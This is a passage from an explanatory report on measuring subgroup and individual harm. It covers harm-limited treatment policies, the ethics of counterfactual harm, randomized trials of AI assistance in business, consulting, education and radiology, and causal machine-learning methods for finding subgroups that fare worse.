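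The limit holds even if the models are inaccurate, though poor models lead to worse choices about whom to treat. If the models are accurate and the sample is large, the method comes close to the best average outcome that any policy can achieve within the limit, allowing for the worst possible pairing of outcomes. If the data come from records of past decisions rather than an experiment, the limit holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the analyst has correctly modeled either who received treatment or how outcomes depend on it.

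In simulations with a 10% limit, Jin and Egami paired the outcomes in the most harmful way the data allowed. A standard method that maximizes the average outcome went far over the limit, as did an earlier harm-limiting method that assumes the two outcomes tend to go together. The data look the same whether or not that assumption is true, so a user of the earlier method would have had no warning.

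The guarantee limits the number of people harmed as a share of everyone, including those the policy leaves untreated. If a policy treats only 5% of people, a 2.5% limit allows it to harm half of those it treats. The limit holds only on average across the datasets the experiment might have produced, so a policy learned from an unlucky sample can exceed it. The guarantee also assumes that future users resemble the participants.

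### A test on conversations about conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami tried the method on an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief. Some then talked with a GPT model prompted to argue them out of it, and the rest had a neutral conversation with the model. Jin and Egami counted a final belief score below 50 as a good outcome. They used 80% of participants to build the policy and tested it on the other 667, with a harm limit of 2.5%.

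| Policy | People given the persuasive conversation | Estimated harm rate (standard deviation) | Share with a good outcome (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% (1.11) | 27.4% (2.2) |
| Method aiming for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.47% (0.94) | 25.4% (2.5) |
| Method aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.07% (0.86) | 25.0% (2.3) |
| Treat 2.5% of people at random | 16 | 0.10% (0.02) | 10.4% (1.8) |
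| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% (1.9) |

The version optimized for the best average outcome kept most of the benefit while withholding the persuasive conversation from 62 people. The random policy also met the limit, but only by treating hardly anyone.

Jin and Egami conclude that treating everyone breaks the 2.5% limit, but the evidence is weak. The harm figures estimate the most harm compatible with the data, so the true rate could be much lower, or even zero. The estimates are also imprecise, since the 3.92% is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the limit, and the 2.47% is so close that the true upper bound could easily exceed the limit. The test shows that the method can keep estimated harm under a strict limit without giving up much benefit, but it can't show that leaving out those 62 people spared anyone harm.

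Without the recorded characteristics, which included each person's initial belief, the highest possible harm rate from treating everyone would have been about 10%, the share who ended below 50 after a neutral conversation. Using those characteristics lowered the estimate to 3.92%. But the 50-point cutoff makes this a narrow measure of harm. Someone whose belief the conversation pushed from 60 to 90 would not count as harmed, because a score of 60 after a neutral conversation would have been a bad outcome too.

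### Why the limit does not protect each group

The e/p ceiling on a group's failure rate also applies to its harm rate. With an overall limit of 2.5%, the harm rate can reach 25% in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The hospital's lowest possible harm rate, 1.2%, would be well within the limit, even though every harmed patient would belong to the smaller group.

Jin and Egami's simulations show how unevenly a policy can spread the risk. In one, half the population stood to gain a lot from treatment but had a relatively high possible harm rate, while two smaller groups had little to gain or lose. The policy designed for the best average outcome gave most of its treatments to the first group, and the one designed to treat the most people concentrated on the other two.

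They suggest protecting a named group by running the whole procedure within it, using only participants from that group to calculate the p-values. The guarantee then applies to the group itself. But the smallest possible p-value with n participants is 1/(1 + n), so with a 2.5% limit the policy can't treat anyone until it has set aside at least 39 participants from the group. The conspiracy experiment set aside roughly 1,330 participants for this step, so a group making up 1% of the population would supply about 13. The policy would therefore withhold the persuasive conversation from the whole group, including the people it would have helped.

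A limit on harm doesn't necessarily favor the people who are worst off, either. Scauda and colleagues rank groups much as Jin and Egami do, by the average gain from a change of treatment divided by the highest possible harm. In one of their invented examples, the best treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, 50 points against 40, but up to 15% of its members could be harmed, compared with 5% in the second. The second group therefore ranks first, even though it was already doing better. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that their limit doesn't protect every subgroup. Each subgroup could have its own limit, but there would no longer be a single ranking.

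Small samples make such rankings unstable. Scauda and colleagues applied theirs to I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial with 987 patients and ten treatment arms, to find the combinations of treatment and tumor type that doctors might drop first. In simulated trials of the same size, only about half of the top three combinations matched the true ranking, and the same was true of the top six.

### Whether harm that nobody can observe should count

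The harm rate matters to a decision only if harming one person counts for more than rescuing another. Suppose each rescued patient counts as 1 and each harmed patient as −w. The average effect is the share rescued minus the share harmed, so the total per patient is

average effect − (w − 1) × harm rate

If w is 1, the harm rate doesn't affect the total, so the trial is enough to show whether the total is positive. In the hospital, the average effect is 1.5 points and the harm rate is between 1.2% and 28.5%. The total must be positive if w is below about 1.05 and negative if w is above 2.25. Between those values, its sign depends on the exact harm rate, which the trial can't determine.

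The case for giving harm extra weight starts from the idea that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in an earlier paper also called *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the first harms nobody, while 10% of patients given the second die when they would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer the first. They propose subtracting a penalty for expected harm from the usual measure of how well a patient does, and letting the decision-maker choose the size of the penalty. When they applied this to choosing drug doses, they found doses that were much less harmful and just as effective.

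A trial that recorded only survival could not distinguish those two treatments, since Kallus's range is 0% to 20% for both. The example is persuasive because it specifies how each drug works, and Richens and colleagues likewise calculate harm from a causal model that they assume is known. In practice, doctors might be able to recognize deaths from drug toxicity. A hospital could then count those deaths as a separate bad outcome, without estimating how many patients would otherwise have lived.

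Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, study policies that weigh gains and losses differently. The more weight losses receive, the less likely the best policy is to recommend action. Whenever the weights differ, the best policy depends on a quantity that is not identified. They therefore look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best one. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, reply that this is only one of several reasonable ways to handle the uncertainty, and that the others can lead to different decisions even with unlimited data.

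Dawid and Senn reject the approach as "dangerously misguided". They mainly object that giving each kind of patient the treatment with the better recovery rate produces the most recoveries, so any policy that departs from this to avoid harm must produce fewer. As they describe Mueller and Pearl's approach, a doctor weighs the chance that a treatment rescues a patient against the chance that it harms the patient. If harm counts three times as much as benefit, the men in the example should go without the drug, because their 49% chance of rescue is less than three times their 21% chance of harm. Only 21% of them would then recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn chose the weight of three, though, and with a weight of two the men would get the drug.

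In that example, the clinic would do better than either answer by letting each man choose for himself, because 70% would then recover. Dawid and Senn argue more generally that learning something new about the patient, such as which treatment he would choose, is more useful than using the same information to refine an estimate of harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud say that they favor neither side, but most of their arguments count against using individual harm. They argue that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will in general let more people die. They also object that no patient can ever find out whether a treatment harmed them, so nobody can check such a policy by direct observation. They offer a different definition, under which a treatment is harmful if it worsens the average outcome of patients with the same relevant characteristics. Trials can measure harm in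 this sense, which is close to what subgroup harm means here. This definition would not count the 21% of men as harmed unless the doctor knew which men would decline the drug.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility (2026)* defends the other side by showing that preferences about what would have happened under a different decision can follow a consistent set of rules. It argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value, because those values reflect ethical judgments and legal requirements. The consistency result answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't make the harm rate easier to measure.

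The critics are right that giving harm extra weight reduces recoveries whenever it changes the decision. Whether avoiding harm justifies that loss is an ethical question, and a hospital that accepts fewer recoveries for this reason is not making a statistical mistake. Kallus's bounds allow an indirect check of such a policy, so the objection that nobody can check it is only partly right. The policy breaks the agreed limit if the lowest possible harm rate is above it, and complies if the highest is below it. With a limit of 5%, however, the hospital's range of 1.2% to 28.5% would not show whether the policy complies.

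## What randomized trials of AI assistance found about who gains and who loses

A randomized trial can measure an AI system's average effect on any group that researchers can identify before the trial starts, which makes it the most direct test for subgroup harm. It can't count how many individuals the system harms. Trials of AI assistance have found harm to particular groups of people, and they have also found harm on particular kinds of task, which can affect anyone.

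### What randomization makes possible

When people choose whether to use an AI system, those who use it may differ from those who don't in ways that would have affected their outcomes anyway. If access is assigned at random instead, any differences between the characteristics of the two trial arms, recorded or not, are due to chance. The same is true within any group defined before assignment, such as women or people over 60, because its members are also assigned at random.

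Randomization doesn't ensure that groups formed afterwards are comparable. People who follow an AI system's advice may do better than people who ignore it simply because the followers are more diligent, so comparing the two groups provides only weak evidence about the effect of the advice.

To find out whether the effect in a group differs from the effect on everyone else, researchers usually fit an equation like this one:

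Y = a + b × AI + c × G + d × (AI × G)

Here AI is 1 for people given access and 0 for the rest, and G is 1 for members of the group. The effect outside the group is b and the effect inside it is b + d. An interaction test checks whether d could plausibly be zero. In the hospital from the earlier sections, b is +3 points and d is −15, so the effect in the smaller group is −12. If d is clearly different from zero, that shows only that the groups respond differently. To establish subgroup harm, researchers also need an interval for b + d that lies below zero.

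A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are statistically significant. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another simply because the first group is larger.

### How many participants a trial needs

For a yes-or-no outcome and two arms of equal size, the total number of participants is roughly

N = 2 × 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

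where p₀ and p₁ are the recovery rates without and with the AI. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level. For the hospital, the formula gives the following numbers.

| What the trial has to detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| The average gain of 1.5 points | about 28,800 |
| The smaller group's 12-point loss, if researchers name the group in advance | about 4,900 |
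| The same loss, if the group is one of 100 candidates | about 11,800 |

Detecting the 12-point loss requires only about 490 patients from the smaller group, but a trial has to recruit ten times that many patients to include them. With 100 candidate groups, researchers need stronger evidence for each one, because chance alone would otherwise produce several false alarms. The last row uses the simplest correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by 100.

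In this example, a trial big enough to confirm the hospital's average gain would therefore have more than enough data to detect the group's loss, even among 100 candidate groups. It would miss the loss only if nobody had recorded the characteristic that defines the group, or nobody had thought to test it.

A trial large enough to detect an overall benefit can be too small to detect harm in a subgroup. If a treatment raised recovery from 70% to 82% overall, a trial of about 390 patients could detect the benefit. A subgroup making up a tenth of those patients would have only 39 people, far too few to detect a loss of the same size. Small losses are hard to detect in any case. If the hospital's smaller group lost 3 points instead of 12, the trial would need about 75,000 participants to detect it.

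Differences in effect between groups are also harder to measure than the average effect. If the groups are two equal halves, the estimate for each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. A trial would therefore need four times as many participants to detect a difference as large as the average effect.

### A business assistant in Kenya

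*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI business adviser on 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included poultry farms and computer shops. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen 322 got free access to a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got business training guides. Only one of the 640 owners later mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business, so the baseline was close to no help at all.

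The researchers surveyed all the owners three times before access began and four times in the two months after, and 97% completed every survey. The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, measured in standard deviations. Low performers are owners who scored below the median on this index before the trial.

| Owners | Effect of the assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
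| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between the two | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

Low performers did 8% to 10% worse than they would have with the guides, and high performers did perhaps 15% better. The overall estimate corresponds to a 3% to 4% rise in profits and revenue, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the tool was cheap, probably harmless, and might help a little.

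The low performers' loss is the most precise of these estimates. High performers' earnings vary a great deal, and a few very large figures make their average effect hard to estimate. Capping the top 5% of earnings figures instead of the top 1% reduced the estimated gain for high performers from 0.19 to 0.10 and the overall effect to −0.01. The loss for low performers remained clear with this cap, and also without adjustment for the owners' earlier characteristics. Without that adjustment, however, the interval for the difference between the groups included zero.

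The split by earlier performance was mostly planned. Before assigning anyone to an arm, Otis and colleagues registered their analysis and named three characteristics that might change the effect: earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. They also balanced the two arms by quartile of earlier performance. The plan didn't specify the equation for comparing groups, which left some room for choice. Neither gender nor previous ChatGPT use made a detectable difference. When the appendix to the published version corrects for the number of tests, the p-value for the difference by earlier performance rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The corrected p-value is 0.02 for the low performers' loss and 0.09 for the high performers' gain, so the evidence for the gain is weak.

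The estimated gain for high performers has shrunk since the first version of the study. In December 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) reported that high performers did just over 20% better. Two months later the figure was just over 15%. The version in the journal *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that they "may have benefited by over 15%", and puts the difference between the groups at just over 0.20 standard deviations. A magazine article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), again states the 15% gain without a hedge. The estimated loss for low performers has stayed between 8% and 10% throughout.

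Otis and colleagues have changed their explanation more than their numbers. They first thought that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but they dropped this explanation in a later draft. A model trained on the owners' questions distinguished low performers from high performers no better than chance, and both groups received similar advice. In that draft, the researchers argue instead that the two groups acted on different parts of the advice. In the published appendix, 41% of low performers without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising among their business changes, and access to it raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Discounts and advertising reduce profits if they don't bring in more customers.

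Because the assistant was assigned at random, the rise in discounts and advertising is probably a real effect of access, although the researchers looked for it after seeing the results. The trial doesn't show that the discounts caused the loss. It also doesn't show that AI advice is worse for struggling owners than human advice, since most trials of human mentoring haven't reported results by owners' earlier performance.

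The evidence that this assistant hurt low performers on average over two months is good for a single trial of this size. The evidence that it helped high performers is much weaker. A company could have found the loss with a few hundred users, because it had a measure of how each business was doing beforehand and a reason to split the results by that measure.

### Harm on a kind of task

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in 2023, also with GPT-4. About half worked on launching a new shoe, in 18 tasks the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did them well. The rest recommended which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed this problem so that the spreadsheet suggested the wrong answer and consultants could find the right one only by reading interview notes carefully.

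| Consultants | Quality of work on the shoe tasks (scale of 1 to 10) | Correct answer on the brand problem | Persuasiveness of the brand recommendation (scale of 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.4 | 84% | 5.9 |
| With GPT-4 | 5.7 | 71% | 6.9 |
| With GPT-4 and training in how to use it | 5.9 | 60% | 7.3 |

The brand problem shows that AI can harm performance on a particular kind of task. The consultants who did worse with it weren't weaker or less experienced than the others, and they would probably have gained from AI on the shoe tasks. Training may have made the harm worse, although the gap between 71% and 60% could be due to chance. The last column shows that graders preferred the recommendations written with AI, including the wrong ones. They were scoring persuasiveness and didn't know the right answer. A company that tested the tool by asking reviewers how good the reports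 were would have recorded an improvement, even though accuracy fell.

The researchers used a single problem, chosen so that GPT-4 would fail, so their result can't show how often consultants face such problems in practice. Today's models are also far stronger. But if AI assistance harms performance on one kind of task, it causes subgroup harm when one group does that task more often than others. Otis and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical numbers when they still favored their first explanation.

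| | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on easier tasks | +50% | +35% |
| Effect of AI on harder tasks | −35% | −45% |
| Share of AI use that goes to harder tasks | 75% | 25% |
| Overall effect | −13.75% | +15% |

Low performers could lose from AI assistance overall while high performers gain, even if AI's effect on each kind of task is better for low performers. This could happen if low performers mostly bring it their hardest problems. A benchmark that compared the two groups on identical tasks would then give the wrong answer about who is worse off. The questions in the Kenyan trial did not fit this explanation, but the same pattern could arise in any system whose users choose what to ask.

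Harm can also be hidden by when results are measured. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school math students. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students who practiced with a plain version of the chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without it, then scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Another version, which gave hints and withheld answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. The plain version's average effect on the later test was negative, so aggregate testing would have caught the harm if it measured what students could do without the chatbot, but not if it measured only their practice scores, which improved.

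FutureEd's *From the Field* reports on a newer experiment from the same line of research, a draft study led by Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania in which teachers used AI for their work. It points to harm among students, which was greatest for those whose teachers had been weaker instructors before the experiment. Those students also scored lower on final exams. Because the students' risk depended on who taught them, an analysis that divided them only by their own grades, sex or background could miss the harm.

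### When the weakest gain most

Many trials have found the opposite of the Kenyan result. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that both the weaker and the stronger half of their consultants did better with AI on the shoe tasks, and that the weaker half improved more. They measured each half's improvement from a first task, done without AI, to a second task, done with it. People who happen to do badly on a first task tend to do better on the next one anyway, so some of the weaker half's larger improvement may have nothing to do with AI. But the overall gain, which comes from comparing the randomized arms, was large enough that harm to either half on these tasks is unlikely.

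Otis and colleagues also cite a study of customer support in which the gains went mainly to less skilled workers, and a study of law school exams in which AI helped the weakest students enormously and made the strongest do worse. Comparing the law exams with the Kenyan trial shows how hard it is to predict whether the weakest or the strongest will lose. Otis and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments limited people to narrow tasks where the AI's suggestions were either mostly useful or mostly harmful, while a business owner has to pick a few good ideas out of about two dozen of mixed quality. If they are right, a trial on fixed tasks is weak evidence about a system that gives open-ended advice.

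In most studies of AI help for radiologists, the less experienced also gain more. These studies usually have the same doctors read the same scans with and without AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, AI raised the share of cancers caught from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, and the interval for that change ran from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.4. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* also found the largest gains among less experienced readers. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists.

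A study in which each doctor reads many scans can estimate the average effect of AI on each doctor, which a trial with a single outcome per person can't do. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports results for each of three radiologists who looked for a bowel obstruction on children's X-rays. With AI, the share of healthy children they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 93% on average. Nearly four fifths of that improvement came from one radiologist, who correctly cleared only 55% without it. Two of the three caught slightly fewer real cases with AI, which would put their patients at risk if the differences are real, but differences that small could easily be chance.

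Few studies publish the data needed to check who gains and who loses from AI assistance. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, notes that none of the included studies reported paired results for individual readers and cases.

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. In the trial's earlier results, which appear in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women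 with AI and 5.1 without, and had 44% less reading work with AI.

Age and breast density are the obvious characteristics to check, since cancer becomes more common with age and dense tissue can hide a tumor. But because cancer is rare, even a trial of this size has limited power to detect harm within subgroups. A group that makes up a quarter of the women would have about 13,000 in each arm, and at 5.1 per 1,000 the radiologists without AI would find about 68 cancers among them. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting harm to that group only if the number found with AI dropped to about 39. For a group of one tenth, it would have to drop from 27 to about 10. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening finds more cancers overall, and it could rule out a very large drop in detection in a large group, but it could easily miss a moderate drop in a small one.

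### Inequality in A/B tests

Online platforms routinely run randomized trials called A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random sets of users and compares the average results. OpenAI did this with updates to its model GPT-4o. Sample size is rarely a problem for a company with millions of users, but the company may not know which groups to examine or may lack the data to identify them.

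Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe a method that LinkedIn, the professional network, used to look for uneven effects without naming any groups. Besides the average outcome in each arm, such as the number of visits or job applications per user, they calculate the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

A = 1 − (1/μ) × [mean of x^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

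Here x is a user's outcome, μ is the mean outcome, and ε sets how much weight the index gives to the users with the lowest outcomes. The index is 0 when everyone has the same outcome and rises toward 1 as a few users take a larger share. When ε is 1, the index equals one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. Saint-Jacques and colleagues show how to test whether two arms differ in the index by more than chance, and they analyzed thousands of LinkedIn's experiments this way. They also calculate the effect on the whole site, because a feature that helps all of its users equally still increases inequality if the company offers it only to people who were already doing well.

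An increase in inequality, like a performance gap, is a reason to look closer, but it isn't the same as subgroup harm. Suppose half of a site's users currently get 4 useful contacts a month and the other half get 16, and the company tries three new versions.

| Version | First half of users | Second half of users | Mean | Atkinson index (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4 | 16 | 10 | 0.20 |
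| A | 4 | 25 | 14.5 | 0.31 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 4 | 10 | 0.20 |

Version A raises inequality and leaves nobody worse off. Version B raises the mean and removes inequality, but the second half of users lose 5 contacts each. Version C changes neither the mean nor inequality, even though half the users lose three quarters of their contacts. The index compares only the spread of outcomes in the two arms, not who gets which outcome. If the second half were long-standing members and the first half new ones, an interaction test by length of membership would reveal the loss under both B and C.

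## Whether subgroups found by algorithms hold up in new data

When nobody knows which groups an AI system might harm, researchers can have an algorithm search trial data for groups that fared worse with the system than without it. Most of these algorithms come from drug trials, but they work the same way when a trial compares care with and without AI. A search can find real harms that nobody thought to test for, as well as false ones.

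Suppose a trial of 4,000 patients compares a new treatment with an old one, and the two work equally well, each curing 70% of patients. An analyst divides the patients into 20 groups of 200 and picks the group in which the new treatment looks worst. On average, the new treatment's cure rate in that group will appear about 12 percentage points lower by chance alone, which is as large as the real loss in the hospital's smaller group. An algorithm that tries thousands of ways to divide patients will find even more extreme groups. Bi and colleagues note that a clustering algorithm will divide even a uniform population into groups, and that testing those groups on the same data exaggerates the evidence for them. Researchers therefore have to test the groups on patients whose data the algorithm didn't use.

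### How the algorithms estimate effects

The simplest way to estimate a conditional effect is to fit two models of the outcome, m₁ on the patients who got the treatment and m₀ on those who didn't, and subtract one prediction from the other:

estimated effect for a patient with records X = m₁(X) − m₀(X)

A T-learner fits one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then estimates the treatment effect as the difference between their predictions. Both models can be fairly accurate while the difference between them is badly wrong. If each is typically off by 5 points and their errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by about 7, which is too much error to reliably detect an effect that varies by only 2 or 3 points between patients. An S-learner fits one model to everyone, with treatment as one more input. An X-learner uses each arm's model to estimate the outcomes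 that patients in the other arm would have had if they had been in that arm, then models the differences between those estimates and the observed outcomes.

A causal forest searches directly for differences in treatment effect. It averages the estimates from many decision trees, each of which splits patients repeatedly, for example by age and then by blood pressure. An ordinary tree uses the splits that best separate good outcomes from bad ones, whereas a causal tree uses those where the effect of treatment differs most. Each tree uses one half of its sample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects in the resulting groups, so a chance pattern that produced a split would reappear in the estimate only by coincidence.

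To check any of these methods, researchers need a measure of effect that they can average over whatever group the method picks out. A common choice is the doubly robust score, which starts from the predicted difference and corrects it using what actually happened to the patient. In a trial that assigns half its patients to each arm, the score is

m₁(X) − m₀(X) + 2 × [Y − m₁(X)] for a treated patient

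m₁(X) − m₀(X) − 2 × [Y − m₀(X)] for an untreated patient

Suppose the models predict that 70% of a certain kind of patient recover with treatment and 60% without it, but the true rates are 50% and 60%. The models predict a gain of 10 points, but the true effect is a loss of 10. The treated patients' scores average 10 + 2 × (50 − 70) = −30 points, and the untreated patients' scores average +10. The overall mean is −10, which matches the true effect.

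One patient's score is almost useless on its own, since a treated patient here scores +70 after recovering and −130 otherwise. But the average over a group is right even when the outcome models are wrong, if researchers know each patient's chance of treatment and fitted the models on other people. With records of past decisions, researchers have to estimate the chance of treatment too. The average is then right, in large samples, if either the outcome models or the treatment model is right, which is why the scores are called doubly robust.

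### Two checks on held-out patients

The economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed a way to check a model's predictions on patients not used to fit it. The analyst fits the model on part of the trial data, predicts the treatment effect for each remaining patient, and sorts those patients by predicted effect into groups, such as fifths. Within each group, the analyst compares the outcomes of treated and untreated patients. The comparison is fair because the groups depend only on characteristics recorded before treatment was assigned. If the model works, the observed effect rises from the lowest group to the highest. Evidence of subgroup harm requires an observed effect clearly below zero in the lowest group. Because the result depends on how the analyst split the trial data, the analyst repeats the process with many random splits and reports the median, with a wider interval to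 allow for the extra uncertainty.

Holding out patients to check a subgroup requires a larger trial. Detecting the hospital's 12-point loss took about 4,900 patients when researchers could name the group beforehand. If they hold out a third of the trial, that third alone must include about 4,900 patients, so the whole trial needs about 14,700. Even this total assumes the model places exactly the right tenth of patients in the lowest band.

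Bands also force the analyst to choose cutoffs. The rank-weighted average treatment effect, from Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues, avoids this by judging the whole ranking. For a safety test, the analyst ranks held-out patients from the most expected harm to the least, then calculates for every fraction q

excess harm(q) = average effect on everyone − average effect on the top fraction q

and averages the result over all values of q from 0 to 1. A useless ranking scores about zero. In the hospital, a ranking that put the whole smaller group first would have an excess of 13.5 points for every fraction up to a tenth. The excess then shrinks as patients from the larger group come in, and the average is about 3.5 points. Another version gives larger fractions more weight. It is better at detecting differences spread over many patients, while the plain average is better at detecting harm concentrated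 in a few.

Both checks lose their value if an analyst tries many models on the held-out patients and reports the one that passes. Bi and colleagues make the related point that a separate test sample doesn't fully solve the problem if the analyst picked the claim from many candidates.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on patients whose data had not been used to fit them. The data came from the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients). Both trials randomly assigned about half their patients to aspirin soon after a stroke. The researchers fitted each method on two thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest, repeating the random split up to 1,000 times. They also trained on European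 patients and tested on everyone else, and trained on one trial and tested on the other. No method was consistently reliable, even on held-out patients from the same trial.

One measure, the c-for-benefit, is how often the model correctly predicts which of two pairs of patients has the larger observed effect. Each pair consists of a treated patient and an untreated one with the same predicted effect, and the difference in their outcomes is the pair's observed effect. Guessing scores 0.5. A second measure compares predicted and observed effects across bands of patients. It scores 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than assuming that aspirin affects everyone equally, and below 0 for worse ones. These are some of the results from the International Stroke Trial for death or dependency six months after the stroke.

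| Method | c-for-benefit, training patients | c-for-benefit, held-out patients | Band measure, training patients | Band measure, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| T-learner, random forest | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −5.86 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| X-learner, Bayesian trees | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

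The random forest looked almost perfect on the patients it was trained on but did no better than chance on held-out patients. Of the 16 methods with a band score, 14 did worse on held-out patients than assuming that aspirin works equally well for everyone. The X-learner in the table's last row is an exception, but Chen and colleagues report that no method's performance held up across trials. Many of the same methods predicted patients' outcomes well, so accurately predicting who will die or become dependent is not evidence that a model can predict whom aspirin helps.

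Aspirin's benefit may have varied little between patients. It prevented about 10 deaths or repeat strokes per 1,000 patients in the first few weeks, and later left about 13 fewer per 1,000 dead or dependent. Even if half the patients got all of that later benefit, the effect would be only 2.6 percentage points in that half and 0 in the other. If about half of untreated patients have a bad outcome, a model that identified the two halves perfectly would have a c-for-benefit of only about 0.51. With some 3,000 pairs of held-out patients, chance typically shifts the score by about 0.01, so nobody could distinguish this model from guessing.

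Scores close to 1, which Chen and colleagues treat as the ideal, are far out of reach for a yes-or-no outcome. If treatment helped half of all patients by 10 percentage points and harmed the other half by 10, a perfect model would score only about 0.56, because most of what happens to any pair of patients has nothing to do with the treatment.

Chen and colleagues reply that aspirin's effects probably vary, since other research suggests that it is less effective at preventing clots in postmenopausal women than in men. They also say that their concern is with the methods, whether or not aspirin's effects vary. They are right about the methods, because every one predicted substantial variation between patients and almost none of it held up. A wide spread of predicted effects is therefore not evidence that real effects differ. But results for a treatment with such a small effect can't establish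 whether the methods would miss a group that loses 12 points.

*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports a simulation of 20,000 patients whose response to treatment depended on their characteristics. Several methods based on logistic regression estimated the effects accurately, as did a T-learner that used support vector machines. The causal forest and the random forest T-learner did poorly. The simulation generated outcomes from a logistic formula, which favored logistic methods, so it doesn't show that they are better in general. More usefully, graphs comparing training and held-out patients distinguished the methods that had failed from those that had succeeded. The models failed to estimate the effects accurately when they could use only characteristics that barely changed the effect.

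### Why grouping patients by risk does better

Researchers can group patients by their risk of a bad outcome and compare the treatment's effect across those groups, instead of searching for differences in effect directly. The PATH Statement, guidance from an expert panel in 2020, recommends this approach, called risk modeling, for trials in which the treatment works overall. It advises keeping effect modeling, which estimates differences in effect directly, for cases where researchers already have good reason to expect particular characteristics to change the treatment's effect.

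Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the guidance. The reports covered 162 trials, and some contained more than one analysis. In 24 of the reports, they found variation that was both credible and large enough to change which treatment a doctor should recommend.

| | Risk models | Effect models |
|---|---|---|
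| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Authors claimed that effects varied | 23 | 31 |
| Reviewers found the claim credible | 20 (87% of claims) | 10 (32% of claims) |

Part of the advantage is statistical, because a risk model learns from all the patients' outcomes, which is much easier than learning how an effect varies. Researchers then have only one ranking to test, whereas the typical effect model considered 17 characteristics in about 2,300 patients.

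Any drug that lowers risk by a constant proportion has a larger absolute benefit for people at higher risk. For example, a drug that prevents a quarter of deaths saves 10 in 100 patients whose risk of death is 40%, but only 1 in 100 whose risk is 4%. Of the 23 risk-model claims, 13 described this kind of difference in benefit.

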